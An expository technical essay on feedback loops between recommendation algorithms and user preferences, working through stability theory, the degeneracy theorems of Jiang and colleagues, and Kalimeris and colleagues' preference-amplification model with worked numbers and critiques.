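# Feedback loops between recommendation algorithms and user preferences: when preferences settle and under what conditions

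## What is the feedback loop, and what would it mean for it to settle?

A recommender system is software that selects items, such as videos, songs, news articles or products, for the users of an online platform. It uses each person's clicks, purchases and viewing time to predict what they will respond to next, and it chooses what to show them based on that prediction. If the items shown also change what the person likes, the system is measuring preferences that its own earlier choices helped to form, and it uses that measurement to make its next choices. This is the feedback loop between a recommendation algorithm and its users.

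Standard methods for building recommenders leave out half of the loop, the effect of recommendations on preferences. *Accounting for AI and Users Shaping One Another* (Dean, Dong and colleagues, 2024), a critical survey of mathematical models of these interactions, points out that common designs treat each viewer's preferences as fixed quantities to be discovered. In a growing body of theoretical work, researchers let both preferences and recommendations change and study whether they ever settle. The answer depends on how people respond to what they see, how the recommender chooses what to show them, and what exactly one expects to settle.

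### One turn of the loop

A list of numbers p, the preference vector, describes what a viewer on a video site likes at a given moment, with one entry for each attribute a video can have. Another list q of the same length describes a video. *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations* (Dean and Morgenstern, 2022) gives the example of movies, where an entry of q could stand for a genre or a theme, and the matching entry of p for the viewer's affinity to it. The viewer's overall liking for the video is the inner product p·q, found by multiplying the matching entries and adding the results.

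The recommender cannot observe p, so it keeps an estimate θ and computes θ·q as the predicted liking. Real platforms infer these vectors from data. De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca (2026) write in *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* that matrix factorisation became dominant in what they call the Netflix Prize era (2006–2010), after a contest in predicting film ratings. This method uses past ratings to infer a vector for every user and every item, typically with 20 to 100 entries each. Today's standard "two-tower" design computes the vectors with two neural networks, one for users and one for items, and usually still compares them by an inner product.

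One turn of the loop then goes as follows.

1. The recommender computes the predicted liking θ·q for every available video.
2. It picks a video, mostly one with a high score.
3. The viewer watches or skips it. In the simplest models the chance of watching is p·q.
4. The recommender updates θ in the light of that response.
5. The viewer's p shifts too, because of the video and in some models because of the viewer's own response to it.

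The next turn starts with a new θ and a new p. Steps 1 to 4 already form a loop, even for a viewer whose tastes never change. When the system shows one video more often than others, it collects more data on that video, which can lead it to show the video even more. Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath (2025), in *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users*, distinguish this data loop from the preference loop, which requires step 5. Dean and colleagues make the same distinction and exclude from their survey any model in which only the recommender's estimate changes.

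For step 2, many models use the softmax rule. It shows item i with probability

exp(κ θ·qᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(κ θ·qⱼ),

where the sum runs over all available items. The number κ is the sharpness of the rule. With κ near zero every video has almost the same chance; with a large κ nearly all the probability goes to the video with the highest predicted liking. Exploration means showing items other than those the system currently predicts the viewer will like best. It costs clicks now and brings in information about the neglected items, so a low κ means more exploration.

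Some numbers make the turn concrete. Let there be one comedy, q = (1, 0), and one documentary, q = (0, 1). The viewer's preferences are p = (0.4, 0.6), so the documentary suits this viewer better. The estimate has it the wrong way round: θ = (0.5, 0.2). With κ = 1 the softmax rule shows the comedy 57% of the time, with κ = 10 it does so 95% of the time. Say the comedy comes up and the viewer watches it. A simple learning rule moves the comedy entry of θ a tenth of the way towards 1, from 0.5 to 0.55. The viewer changes as well. A common rule for this, which De Pasquale and colleagues use in their tutorial, is

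p(t+1) = (1 − α) p(t) + α q(t),

where α, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly one video acts on the viewer. With α = 0.1 the preferences become (0.46, 0.54), and after a second comedy (0.514, 0.486). The viewer now prefers comedies. The recommender's ranking was false at the start and is true two turns later, although the recommender never corrected it. The viewer moved instead.

Attraction to whatever appears on the screen is only one possible rule for step 5. Dean and colleagues also collect models in which viewers turn away from what they see, get bored, or have tastes that follow the seasons. How far real people behave in these ways is an empirical question, and Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, described the experimental results up to then as conflicting.

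### Stationary points and their stability

The vocabulary for settling comes from the theory of dynamical systems, and a map with a single number in it is enough to introduce most of it. Let x be a viewer's interest in some topic, and let each turn of the loop change it by

x(t+1) = m·x(t) + c.

A stationary point is a state x* that the map leaves unchanged, so that x* = m·x* + c. For any m other than 1 there is exactly one, x* = c/(1 − m). With m = 0.9 and c = 0.05 it lies at 0.5. With m = 1.1 and c = −0.05 it lies at 0.5 as well. What happens around the point is entirely different in the two cases, as a viewer who starts at 0.6 finds out:

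| Turn | m = 0.9, c = 0.05 | m = 1.1, c = −0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| 1 | 0.590 | 0.610 |
| 5 | 0.559 | 0.661 |
| 10 | 0.535 | 0.759 |
| 20 | 0.512 | 1.173 |

Subtracting x* from both sides of the update equation gives x(t+1) − x* = m·(x(t) − x*), so every turn multiplies the distance from the stationary point by m. The distance shrinks when m is 0.9 and grows when m is 1.1, so the stationary point attracts nearby preferences under the first map and repels them under the second. A viewer at exactly 0.5 would stay there under either map, but under the second, even a tiny disturbance, such as one unusual video, would start a drift away from 0.5 that does not reverse. Showing that a model has a stationary point therefore does not show that preferences will settle there.

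A stationary point is asymptotically stable if states that start near it stay near it and converge to it. With m = 1 and c = 0, every state is stationary but none is asymptotically stable, because a viewer nudged slightly by a video stays nearby but does not tend to return. With m = 1 and c = 0.05, there is no stationary point, and x grows by 0.05 per turn forever. The same test works for more complicated models. For a curved map, the slope at the stationary point replaces m, and for a vector of preferences, the eigenvalues of the matrix of slopes at that point do. In either case, the point is asymptotically stable if all of these values are smaller than 1 in absolute value.

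Preferences are often represented on a bounded scale. If x must stay between 0 and 1, a viewer who starts at 0.6 under the repelling map reaches 1 in 17 turns and stays there. The bounds make 0 and 1 stationary points too. Everyone who starts above 0.5 ends at 1, and everyone who starts below it ends at 0. The set of starting states that lead to a given stationary point is its basin of attraction, and the original stationary point at 0.5 is the border between the basins of 0 and 1.

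De Pasquale and colleagues describe a version in which the recommender sets the dividing line between viewers. A viewer's opinion p lies between 0 and 1 and follows the averaging rule above. To increase engagement, the recommender shows content with stance 1 to anyone with p above 0.5 and content with stance 0 to everyone else. Two viewers who start at 0.51 and 0.49 end up at opposite extremes. The recommender's switch at 0.5 causes the separation, since the averaging rule would bring the two closer together at each step if both always saw the same content.

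A contraction is a map that shrinks the distance between any two states by at least a constant factor. The map with m = 0.9 is a contraction. For example, viewers at 0.2 and 0.8 start 0.6 apart and are 0.54 apart after one turn. Banach's fixed-point theorem (1922) guarantees that a contraction on a closed range like this one has exactly one stationary point and that every starting state converges to it, so there cannot be rival basins. The rule with the switch is not a contraction. With α = 0.1, viewers at 0.49 and 0.51 move to 0.441 and 0.559 in one turn, and the gap between them grows from 0.02 to 0.118.

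A small model of boredom from Dean and colleagues is an example of a contraction. At each turn, a viewer's attention span halves and then increases by the quality of the video. Watch time is the quality multiplied by the span. The span follows the linear map with m = 0.5, so if the quality stays constant, the span settles at twice that quality from any starting value.

All of this assumes that the same state always leads to the same next state, but real recommenders choose partly at random, and viewers' clicks are not fully predictable. Suppose that the recommender in the example with the switch explores one time in five, drawing a stance uniformly between 0 and 1. De Pasquale and colleagues report that opinions then no longer converge to 0 or 1 but keep fluctuating around intermediate values. These values need not be moderate. A viewer above 0.5 sees an average stance of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 ×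 0.5 = 0.9, and hovers around that. No single state is stationary any more, but there can still be a stationary distribution, which is the long-run share of time that the viewer spends in each part of the scale.

### Three things that can settle

"The loop settles" can thus refer to the user's preferences p, the recommender's model θ, or the long-run distribution of both, and one can easily settle without the others. For example, suppose a site chooses with equal probability between videos for and against a proposal, which is the softmax rule with κ = 0. The viewer's p runs from 0 (against) to 1 (for) and moves a tenth of the way towards the stance of each video shown. It never settles, since every video in favour raises it and every video against lowers it. The viewer clicks a favourable video with probability equal to the current p, and the recommender's θ is the fraction of favourable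 videos shown so far that the viewer has clicked. Because θ averages over the whole history, it converges to 0.5. The long-run distribution also settles, with p having a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of about 0.11. An engineer who watched only θ would conclude that the system had learned this viewer's opinion, even though every new video still shifts it.

The preference can just as easily stay still while the estimate keeps moving. Suppose the viewer's preference p is fixed at 0.7 and the recommender gives each new response a weight of one tenth, a common way to keep an estimate up to date. The estimate θ then jumps up with every click and down with every skip, indefinitely.

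The difference is how much weight the newest observation carries. Lankireddy and colleagues (2025) study a recommender that refits θ by least squares to all responses so far, so the weight of each new response shrinks roughly as 1/t. For a viewer with fixed preferences, they prove that θ converges to p with probability one for any positive κ, provided that the items differ enough to reveal every entry of p. Softmax helps because it always leaves every item some chance of being recommended, so data keep coming in. Their method replaces the noisy process with a differential equation that has the same long-run behaviour, then looks for its stationary points. In general, such an equation can also have limit cycles, which are closed paths that the state travels repeatedly, so a loop can be regular in the long run and still not settle.

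The recommendations also keep varying after θ converges, because at any finite κ the system still draws videos at random, now from a fixed set of probabilities. On a platform that retrains its model in batches, retraining may return the same model, a condition called performative stability, while the individuals behind the data continue to change.

### Echo chambers and filter bubbles

Jiang and colleagues distinguish echo chambers from filter bubbles, two terms for harmful feedback loops that public debate often uses interchangeably. They define an echo chamber as the reinforcement, upwards or downwards, of a user's interest (p) through repeated exposure to an item or category of items. A filter bubble, by their definition, is only the recommender's selection of a limited range of content to show the user.

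A filter bubble and an echo chamber can each occur without the other. A viewer whose tastes never change is in a filter bubble if a very accurate recommender shows them only comedies. Jiang and colleagues note that when exposure reinforces interests, even a recommender that picks items uniformly at random will slowly drive those interests to extremes. The viewer is then in an echo chamber, even though the recommender draws from the whole catalogue.

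Neither term describes a stationary point, which is a state in which preferences have stopped changing. An echo chamber is a process of change. In the model of Jiang and colleagues, an interest can grow without bound, which is an extreme echo chamber with no stationary point. In the linear map, by contrast, a viewer who starts at 0.8 becomes less interested with each turn and settles at the attracting point of 0.5, without any reinforcement. Preferences can still be moving towards a selection of videos that is already narrow, and they can stay constant under a varied selection if the pulls of the different items cancel out. A stationary point is also not in itself good or bad, and it may be close to what the viewer liked at the outset or far from it.

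### Where the models came from

The study of this loop drew on three fields that long had little to do with each other. The first, opinion dynamics, models how people in a network influence one another. In its foundational French–DeGroot model, each person's new opinion is a weighted average of their neighbours' current opinions. The averaging rule for the video viewer has the same form, with the recommender as the only neighbour. *Modelling the Closed Loop Dynamics Between a Social Media Recommender System* (2025) observes that this field concentrated on influence between people and overlooked the algorithms that now decide much of what people see. Opinion dynamics also supplied biased assimilation, the rule by which people move towards content they already like and away from content they dislike. Dean and Morgenstern took this rule from earlier work in which everyone sees the same content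 and applied it to personalised recommendation.

Research on bandit algorithms contributed models of the recommender. A bandit problem, named after the slot machine, involves choosing repeatedly among options with unknown payoffs. The main difficulty is balancing exploration against using what one already knows. Performance is usually measured by regret, the total reward lost compared with the best possible. Classical versions assume that choices do not affect payoffs. Dean and colleagues list several later versions that drop this assumption, including two that are natural models of boredom. In one from 2017, an option loses value each time the algorithm picks it, and in one from 2018, it recovers value while it is not being picked. In 2019, Jiang and colleagues instead modeled the user's interest as a dynamical system and simulated how standard bandit algorithms affect it.

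Work based on control theory treats the recommendation as an input that steers a system and the click as a measurement of that system. Rossi and colleagues presented one of the first closed-loop models of this kind in 2021, with a single user and a simple recommender. In their model, opinions and engagement drove each other upwards. Of the three lines of work, this is the most active in the most recent literature. *Pathological Regimes of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks* (2026) examines when a recommender designed by optimal control, which optimises a long-run objective, produces a well-behaved loop and when the same design produces pathological opinion dynamics. *Structured Positive-Definite Optimal Control Synthesis of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks* (September 2026) argues that designing a recommender is a problem of feedback control as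 well as of prediction and ranking.

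## What happens when every click strengthens the interest behind it?

Suppose a click makes a viewer slightly more interested in an item, and a skip makes them slightly less interested. Jiang and colleagues studied this kind of reinforcement in 2019, in a model that Lankireddy and colleagues count among the earliest of the feedback loop. The model has a single user and treats items, or categories of items, as unrelated to each other. The user's interest in item qᵢ is pᵢ, which can be any number, from large negative values for strong dislike to large positive values for strong interest. It changes only when the recommender shows that item, and then by a random amount that depends on its current value.

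In the version that Jiang and colleagues simulated, the user clicks item i with probability σ(pᵢ) = 1/(1 + e^(−pᵢ)). This is 50% at an interest of 0, 73% at 1 and 27% at −1. A click adds a fixed increment δᵢ to the interest, and a skip subtracts it. The expected change per showing is therefore

δᵢσ(pᵢ) − δᵢ(1 − σ(pᵢ)) = δᵢ(2σ(pᵢ) − 1).

With δᵢ = 0.01 and pᵢ = 1, this comes to +0.0046. As long as δᵢ is positive, the expected change has the same sign as the interest, so both likes and dislikes tend to strengthen. On average, interest moves away from zero, much as values move away from 0.5 in the linear map with m = 1.1. But clicks are partly random, so a user who starts with a slight liking can end up with a dislike, or the reverse. For example, a user who starts at 0.1 clicks 52.5% of the time at first. If the recommender keeps showing the item, this user develops an ever-growing interest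 in about 84% of cases and an ever-growing dislike in the other 16%.

### Weak and strong degeneracy

Jiang and colleagues study the user apart from the recommender by supposing that the same item appears at every step. They define two forms of degeneracy, in which the user's interest p(t) in that item becomes extreme. Each definition requires this to happen with probability 1.

- Weak degeneracy: lim sup |p(t) − p(0)| = ∞. The interest sooner or later passes every bound, but it may come back.
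- Strong degeneracy: lim |p(t) − p(0)| = ∞. The interest eventually leaves every bounded range for good.

For several items, the measure of change is the distance between the vectors p(t) and p(0) instead of the absolute value. For an infinite pool of items, it is the largest change in any single interest.

Theorem 1 (2019) gives conditions for weak degeneracy. Let F(p, x) be the probability that the next step from p is at most x. The theorem requires F to be continuous at (p, 0) for every p. It also requires a level p° such that F(p, 0) < 1 for all p ≥ p° and F(p, 0) > 0 for all p ≤ p°. This means that a user at or above p° always has some chance of moving up, and a user at or below p° always has some chance of moving down.

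The proof starts from an arbitrary range around p°, from −B to B. Within this range, continuity guarantees a number ε > 0 such that a user above p° rises by at least ε with probability at least ε, and a user below p° falls by at least ε with probability at least ε. A run of n such steps, with n slightly more than B/ε, carries the interest out of the range. The probability of such a run is at least εⁿ, a possibly tiny bound that holds from every point in the range. A new attempt begins every n steps, so the probability that k attempts in a row fail is at most (1 − εⁿ)ᵏ, which goes to zero as k grows. The interest therefore leaves the range, and since B was arbitrary, it passes every bound.

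Theorem 2 (2019) establishes strong degeneracy under two additional conditions. No step may be larger than some constant c, and far from the centre the average step must point outwards by more than some ε > 0 (upwards when p is high enough, downwards when it is low enough). Then p(t) goes to ∞ or −∞ with probability 1. Far out, n steps move the interest outwards by at least εn on average, while random deviations from that average grow more slowly than n because the steps are bounded. A run of inward steps can still carry the interest back to the middle, but from far enough out the probability of this is less than one half. By Theorem 1, the interest moves far out again after each return, so the probability that it keeps returning forever is zero.

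Another of their results, Theorem 4, involves no randomness. The user responds to an item whenever their interest in it exceeds a threshold, and the interest rises exactly when it is above the threshold. The threshold may also move, but if from some time on it never moves further in one step than the interest does, it cannot overtake an interest above it. The interest then keeps rising, and it diverges if its steps sum to infinity.

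### A weakly degenerate interest can still settle

The linear map with m = 0.9 and c = 0.05 does not degenerate, since its stationary point attracts. Jiang and colleagues do not consider what happens to their first theorem when such a map has noise in it. Add normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 at every turn:

p(t+1) = 0.9 p(t) + 0.05 + noise.

A normal variable can take any value, so a rise and a fall both have positive probability from every state. The conditions of Theorem 1 therefore hold, and the interest is weakly degenerate. Yet the user's interest also settles as much as a noisy process can, because from any starting state it approaches a stationary distribution, a bell curve with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.23.

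The two facts are compatible because the records that the process sets grow very slowly. *Moments of Maximum* (2019), on the largest value of such processes, cites a theorem by Berman that can be used to calculate their size. The highest value in t turns is roughly √(2 ln t) standard deviations above the mean, minus a small correction. This gives a record of about 1.2 after a thousand turns, 1.6 after a million and 1.9 after a billion, though the first figure is somewhat high because the formula ignores the correlation between successive turns. If the noise could never exceed 0.1 in size, an interest that started between −0.5 and 1.5 would stay in that range forever and Theorem 1 would not apply. Weak degeneracy thus depends on whether rare large steps are possible, and we can infer little from it about where the interest usually lies.

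Strong degeneracy rules out settling. If the interest leaves every bounded range for good, the share of time it spends in any such range goes to zero, so no stationary distribution can exist. The direction of the average step far from the centre decides whether this happens. *On some random walk problems* (2018) describes a classical result by Lamperti. In this result, when the average step is large enough compared with the variance of the steps, the walk escapes if the average step points outward, and keeps returning and has a stationary distribution if it points inward.

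In their simulation, Jiang and colleagues draw each δᵢ uniformly between −0.01 and 0.01, so about half the increments are negative. For those items a click lowers the interest and a skip raises it, as with a viewer who tires of what they watch. The expected change δᵢ(2σ(pᵢ) − 1) then has the opposite sign to the interest and moves it back toward zero. Theorem 1 still applies to these items, but the extra condition of Theorem 2 fails. The paper's statement that, by Theorem 2, the interest in every item goes to ∞ or −∞ is therefore correct only for items with positive increments. When the increment is negative, the interest has a stationary distribution around zero with a standard deviation of about √|δᵢ|, which is 0.1 for δᵢ = −0.01. Even if the recommender showed such an item forever, the user would go on clicking it about half the time.

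### Five recommenders compared

In the main simulation, the recommender shows 5 of 100 items at each step for 5,000 steps. Interests start anywhere between −1 and 1. Jiang and colleagues measured the speed of degeneration as the distance between p(t) and p(0) divided by t, averaged it over 30 runs, and found the following order.

| Speed | Recommender | How it picks the five items |
|---|---|---|
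| Fastest | Optimal Oracle | Largest increments δᵢ |
| 2 | Oracle | Highest true interests pᵢ |
| 3 | Thompson sampling | Draws a plausible click rate for each item from its past clicks and skips, and takes the highest draws |
| 4 | Upper confidence bound (UCB) | Items it has never shown come first, then those with the highest average click rate plus a bonus that shrinks with each showing |
| Slowest | Random | Equal chance for every item |

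The gap between the ends of the table comes from how often each item is shown. With δ = 0.01, interest in an item shown at every step can move by 50 in 5,000 steps. The random recommender shows each item about 250 times, so interest in it can move by at most about 2.5. Under the other four recommenders, the items shown and the strongest interests quickly narrowed to the same five.

The items with negative increments do not change this order. Showing one of them brings its click rate back to about half, so a recommender that chooses by interest or clicks soon switches to an item whose click rate is climbing towards 100%. The random recommender keeps showing them, which makes it slower still. Jiang and colleagues also describe the Optimal Oracle as the model that maximises clicks in the long run. This is doubtful, because it selects for a large increment whatever the starting interest, so some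 of its choices are items that the user already dislikes and soon stops clicking. Their plots of interests under the Oracle show growth in both directions.

Narrowing also appears in a more recent simulation with different assumptions. Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026), in *The Diversity Paradox revisited*, started from real records of Amazon purchases and Last.fm listening, retrained their recommenders at regular intervals, and had simulated users follow recommendations only part of the time. Each user's consumption became less varied over time under every recommender they tested. Some of that decline may come from how they modeled the users, whose independent choices depended partly on their past consumption.

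### Accuracy and exploration

A recommender with exact estimates of the user's interests speeds up degeneration because the expected change in an interest grows with its current level. The expected change is zero at an interest of 0, 46% of δᵢ at 1, and 91% at 3. The recommender picks the items with the highest interest, where reinforcement is closest to full strength. The user then clicks, which raises the interest further and confirms the choice. A less accurate recommender sometimes shows items that the user is about as likely to skip as to click, and the resulting increases and decreases in interest largely cancel.

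Jiang and colleagues argue that the exact recommender is the fastest of all if the fastest-growing items eventually hold the top ranks, which they call the surfacing assumption. This assumption often fails in the simulation. For example, one item might start at 0.9 with an increment of 0.002 and another at 0.3 with an increment of 0.009. If the first is among the top five and rising, the Oracle may never show the second, even though the second would grow far faster.

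Exploration can therefore slow degeneration or speed it up. For a given set of estimates, adding noise to the ranking usually spreads the showings over more items and slows degeneration, as a lower κ would in the softmax rule. But noise can also cause the neglected item with the large increment to be shown, after which it can climb the ranking and overtake other items. Jiang and colleagues tested this by adding uniform random noise to the Oracle's scores in runs of up to 20,000 steps. The Oracle degenerated faster with noise than with exact scores, but among the noisy versions, more noise meant slower degeneration.

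The effect of exploration also depends on which items it brings up on a working platform. In *From Waste to Discovery*, Fan, Meng and colleagues (2026) report online experiments on the video feed of the Chinese shopping platform Taobao. When they injected random items from categories that a user had not seen for 15 days, the number of newly encountered categories rose by 0.12% and total views fell by 0.17%, but neither change was statistically significant. They attribute this to the ranking model, which has almost no data on such pairings of user and category and scores them too high. When they instead injected unfamiliar items that the ranking model had scored highly in the past month but never shown, newly encountered categories rose by 3.47%, which was statistically significant. The experiments measured what people saw and watched, not whether their interests changed.

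### Why the pool of items has to grow

If the interest in an item is strongly degenerate, no schedule of showings can keep it stable. The recommender can only slow the process down or stop showing the item at some point. Since it is hard to tell in practice which items these are, Jiang and colleagues consider limiting how often every item is shown, which requires a steady supply of new items.

A recommender that shows 5 items per step makes 5t recommendations in t steps. If no item may appear more than N times, the recommender needs at least 5t/N different items, so the pool of items must grow at least in proportion to time. With N = 100, it needs at least one new item every 20 steps on average.

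Jiang and colleagues make the stronger claim that in any pool that grows more slowly than linearly, at least one item must appear infinitely often. This is true of a fixed pool but not of every slowly growing one. A recommender with one place per step could show the first item once, the second twice, the third three times, and so on. After t steps it has used only about √(2t) items, and it never returns to an earlier one. But each item appears more times than the last, so no common limit N holds for all of them, and the largest change in any single interest still grows without bound. Jiang and colleagues' measure of degeneracy for infinite pools requires such a limit, which is possible only if the pool grows at least linearly.

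The experiments tested three item pools over 10,000 steps, averaging 10 runs. One pool stayed at 100 items, one grew with the square root of time to 600, and one grew linearly to 50,100. Both oracles degenerated in all three because they kept returning to their top-ranked items however many new ones arrived. Thompson sampling degenerated in the second pool but stopped degenerating in the third. The random recommender and UCB appeared to stop in the second, though UCB's curve still rose slightly. The linear pool suits UCB especially well because it gains five items per step, as many as the recommender shows, so UCB can put unseen items first without ever having to repeat one.

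Under the random recommender, interests appear to stop changing only because the time horizon is limited. Over 10,000 steps, an item from the original 100 appears on average about 500 times in the fixed pool, 128 times in the second pool and 6 times in the linear one. These counts grow without limit, like t, √t and ln t respectively. Even when the pool grows linearly, random selection therefore shows every item infinitely often, and an interest with a positive increment still diverges, though very slowly. A growing pool makes it possible to limit how often each item is shown, but the recommender has to impose that limit.

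Large platforms do have growing pools. *Item Level Exploration Traffic Allocation in Large-scale Recommendation Systems* (2025) mentions millions of new items a day and describes a system that reserves part of the traffic for them, so that new items compete only with one another. Taobao's feed goes further and never shows a user the same item twice, which amounts to N = 1. Even so, Fan and colleagues report that only 6.2% of what the platform shows comes from categories the user has not encountered recently. If clicking on one cooking video strengthens the interest in cooking, a new cooking video continues the same process. The remedy would then need a growing supply of categories, and there is no reason to expect categories to grow as fast as uploads.

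### What the model leaves out

The cooking video example breaks the assumption that items are independent, which Jiang and colleagues name as a main limitation of their model. In that model, a click on one video doesn't change the user's interest in a similar one, and the recommenders learn about each item separately. In later models, a user's reaction to one item also affects their interest in similar items, and the recommender applies what it learns about one item to similar ones.

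Interest is also unbounded, which affects how to read the speeds. At an interest of 5, the user already clicks 99.3% of the time. With δ = 0.01 and an item on constant display, it takes about 500 steps to get there from 1. The remaining 4,500 steps of the simulation can add another 45 to the interest but hardly change the user's behaviour. Jiang and colleagues note that their results carry over to a bounded scale if one stretches it to infinite length. On the scale of click probabilities, strong degeneracy means convergence to 0 or 1, even though the interest itself never settles. The reinforcing version of the model leaves out boredom and any return to old tastes, which could stop the interest short of that extreme.

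Nobody can observe pᵢ directly, either. In the version of the paper on the conference website, Jiang and colleagues report trying their models on MovieLens, a film-ratings dataset in which earlier researchers had found that recommendations narrow over time. The results were inconclusive and depended on which measurable quantity they used to represent the user's interest.

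## Is there a stable stationary point when the recommender learns from the same clicks?

*Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems* (Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues, 2021) drops the assumption that items are independent. Its recommender uses matrix factorisation, so a single estimate θ of the user, with one entry for each item feature, determines the predictions for all items. The paper proves that the feedback loop has exactly one stationary point, which is not asymptotically stable.

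### A user slightly more decided than predicted

The recommender gives each item the score s = θ·q and predicts that the user will like it with probability σ(s), where σ is the same S-shaped function as before. It chooses items by the softmax rule with sharpness κ. When the user responds with y = 1 (like) or y = 0 (no like), it updates its estimate by gradient descent, the standard method for fitting such a model:

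θ(t+1) = θ(t) + η (y − σ(s)) q.

The learning rate η sets the step size. If the user likes an item more often than predicted, θ moves towards that item on average. Kalimeris and colleagues analyse the expected update over the items that might appear and the user's possible responses, so θ follows a deterministic path in their analysis.

The preference state p here consists of the user's true probability of liking each item. For items with a positive score it is

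p(q) = σ(s) + γ r(s) (1 − σ(s)), with r(s) = K s e^(−s²).

For a negative score, σ(s) replaces the factor 1 − σ(s). The function r is the drift function, and K ≈ 2.33 sets its peak to 1. The user's sensitivity γ lies between 0 and 1. A user who somewhat likes an item according to the prediction thus likes it a little more in truth, and a user who somewhat dislikes it dislikes it a little more. With γ = 0.5 the formula gives these values:

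| Score s | Predicted liking | True liking |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 38% | 21% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 52% | 58% |
| 0.5 | 62% | 79% |
| 2 | 88% | 89% |

The drift function peaks at a score of about 0.71 and then declines, because Kalimeris and colleagues assume that people with a firm opinion of an item hardly change it.

### Why zero is the only stationary point

With this user, the expected change in θ is a sum over all items, in which each item contributes c·(θ·q) q. The number c combines the learning rate, the probability of showing the item and the strength of the drift, and it is always positive. The inner product of θ with the whole change is therefore

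θ·Δθ = Σ c (θ·q)².

No term in this sum is negative. If the item vectors span the space, meaning that no direction is perpendicular to all of them, then any nonzero θ gives at least one item a nonzero score, so the sum is positive and the estimate must change. Only θ = 0 is therefore stationary (Lemma 1, 2021). At that point, the recommender predicts 50% for every item, which is also the user's actual probability.

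Lemma 2 (2021) concerns the length of θ, written ‖θ‖. Since

‖θ + Δθ‖² = ‖θ‖² + 2 θ·Δθ + ‖Δθ‖²,

and the last two terms are positive, the estimate gets longer at every step from any start other than zero. It never returns to zero, however close to zero it began, so the stationary point is not asymptotically stable.

The spanning condition is mild for a catalogue of thousands of items with 15 or so features. It fails if, for example, every video has a zero for the same feature. The recommender then never learns anything about that feature, and an estimate that is zero for all the others is stationary whatever its value for that one. *When do recommender systems amplify user preferences* (Bhagat, Kalyanaraman and colleagues, 2021), a summary by the same four researchers, states that no fixed point exists. This differs slightly from the theorem, in which a fixed point exists but the estimate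 moves away from it.

The result holds for every finite κ, because softmax gives every item some chance of appearing. More exploration therefore cannot produce a stable stationary point in this model. The exact shape of the drift function does not matter either, because the proof requires only that the drift have the same sign as the score. This partly answers the question Kalimeris and colleagues raise about which class of users the result holds for. If users were instead slightly less decided than predicted, every contribution would change sign, and with small learning rates θ would shrink to zero.

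### Growth of the individual scores

θ can turn as it gets longer, so not every score necessarily becomes more extreme. According to Lemma 3 (2021), every nonzero score keeps its sign and grows in size at each step if the item features are also decorrelated. This means that, summed over all items, the square of each feature is 1 and the product of any two different features is 0. Engineers often transform their data this way before fitting a model.

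But the proof uses a matrix identity that follows from decorrelation only if there are exactly as many items as features. The items are then all perpendicular to one another, so a response to one does not change the scores of the others. Kalimeris and colleagues criticise this same independence of items in the model of Jiang and colleagues.

With more items than features, the claim can fail, because decorrelation gives all items equal weight while the softmax rule shows some more often than others. A counterexample, which is not from the paper, uses four items: (0.71, 0), (0, 0.71), (0.5, 0.5) and (−0.5, 0.5). They satisfy the condition up to rounding. Let θ = (1, −0.01), κ = 1, γ = 0.5 and η = 1. The second item's score is −0.007, a very slight dislike. The recommender shows the third item 31% of the time, and the user likes it more than predicted, which raises both entries of θ. The fourth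 item would lower the second entry by about as much per showing, but it appears only 11% of the time. After one step θ is about (1.08, 0.006), so the second item's score has become positive.

A weaker statement holds for any number of decorrelated items. Their squared scores sum to ‖θ‖², so by Lemma 2 the scores taken together become more extreme at every step, even if some shrink or change sign.

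### Growing at every step and growing without bound

Lemma 2 doesn't establish that the estimate diverges, because a quantity can grow at every step and still never pass a limit, as the sequence 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875, ... never passes 2. Kalimeris and colleagues nevertheless describe their simulations as diverging in line with the lemma, and they leave the rate of growth as an open question. The following derivation is my own.

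Whether ‖θ‖ grows without limit depends on the sum of the learning rates. Suppose first that the rates sum to infinity, as constant rates do, and that ‖θ‖ stays below some bound R. Since ‖θ‖ only grows, it stays between its initial value and R. In this range, θ·Δθ divided by the learning rate η has a minimum m greater than zero. Each step therefore adds at least 2ηm to ‖θ‖². These additions sum to infinity, which contradicts the bound, so ‖θ‖ must grow without limit.

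If the learning rates have a finite sum, θ converges. The gap between true and predicted liking is never more than about 0.35γ, so one step moves θ by at most 0.35γη times the length of the longest item vector, and the total movement is finite. For example, with γ = 0.5, items of length at most 1, and rates of 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, θ moves by less than 0.29 in total. It converges to a point that is not stationary, where true liking still differs from predicted liking but the recommender has practically stopped learning.

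Even unbounded growth can be extremely slow. Take a single item with one feature, q = 1, so that the score equals θ, and keep the learning rate constant. For large θ, the factor 1 − σ(θ) is close to e^(−θ), and the expected change per step is about

ηγK θ e^(−θ² − θ).

The time needed to reach a given θ therefore grows roughly like e^(θ²), so θ grows roughly like √(ln t). Starting from 0.1 with γ = 0.5 and η = 1, the estimate is about 2.2 after 100 steps, 3.0 after ten thousand, 3.7 after a million and 4.5 after a billion. The corresponding predicted probabilities of liking the item are 90%, 95%, 98% and 99%. The true probabilities are almost the same, since the drift has nearly vanished at these scores. In this case p approaches 1 and θ keeps growing without limit, but both soon change too slowly to matter in practice.

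### Preferences defined by the estimate

All of these results depend on the model's unusual definition of the user. True liking is the recommender's prediction plus a drift, and the formula includes nothing else about the person. If two platforms estimate the same person's score for a video as 0.5 and −0.5, the person likes the video 79% of the time on the first platform and 21% of the time on the second. The model cannot represent a recommender that has the sign of someone's taste wrong, as in the comedy and documentary example, because the user's taste immediately matches the error.

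When γ is zero, there is no drift, so every prediction is exactly right whatever θ is, and every estimate is a stationary point. None of these points attracts nearby estimates, because the user has no independent taste for clicks to pull the estimate towards. A small positive γ removes every stationary point except the one at zero. In reality, if a recommender misjudged a user with firm tastes, the user's clicks would correct it, and this correction might outweigh a mild drift. The theorem is therefore best read as applying to a recommender that already predicts well and whose users are consistently a little more decided than it predicts.

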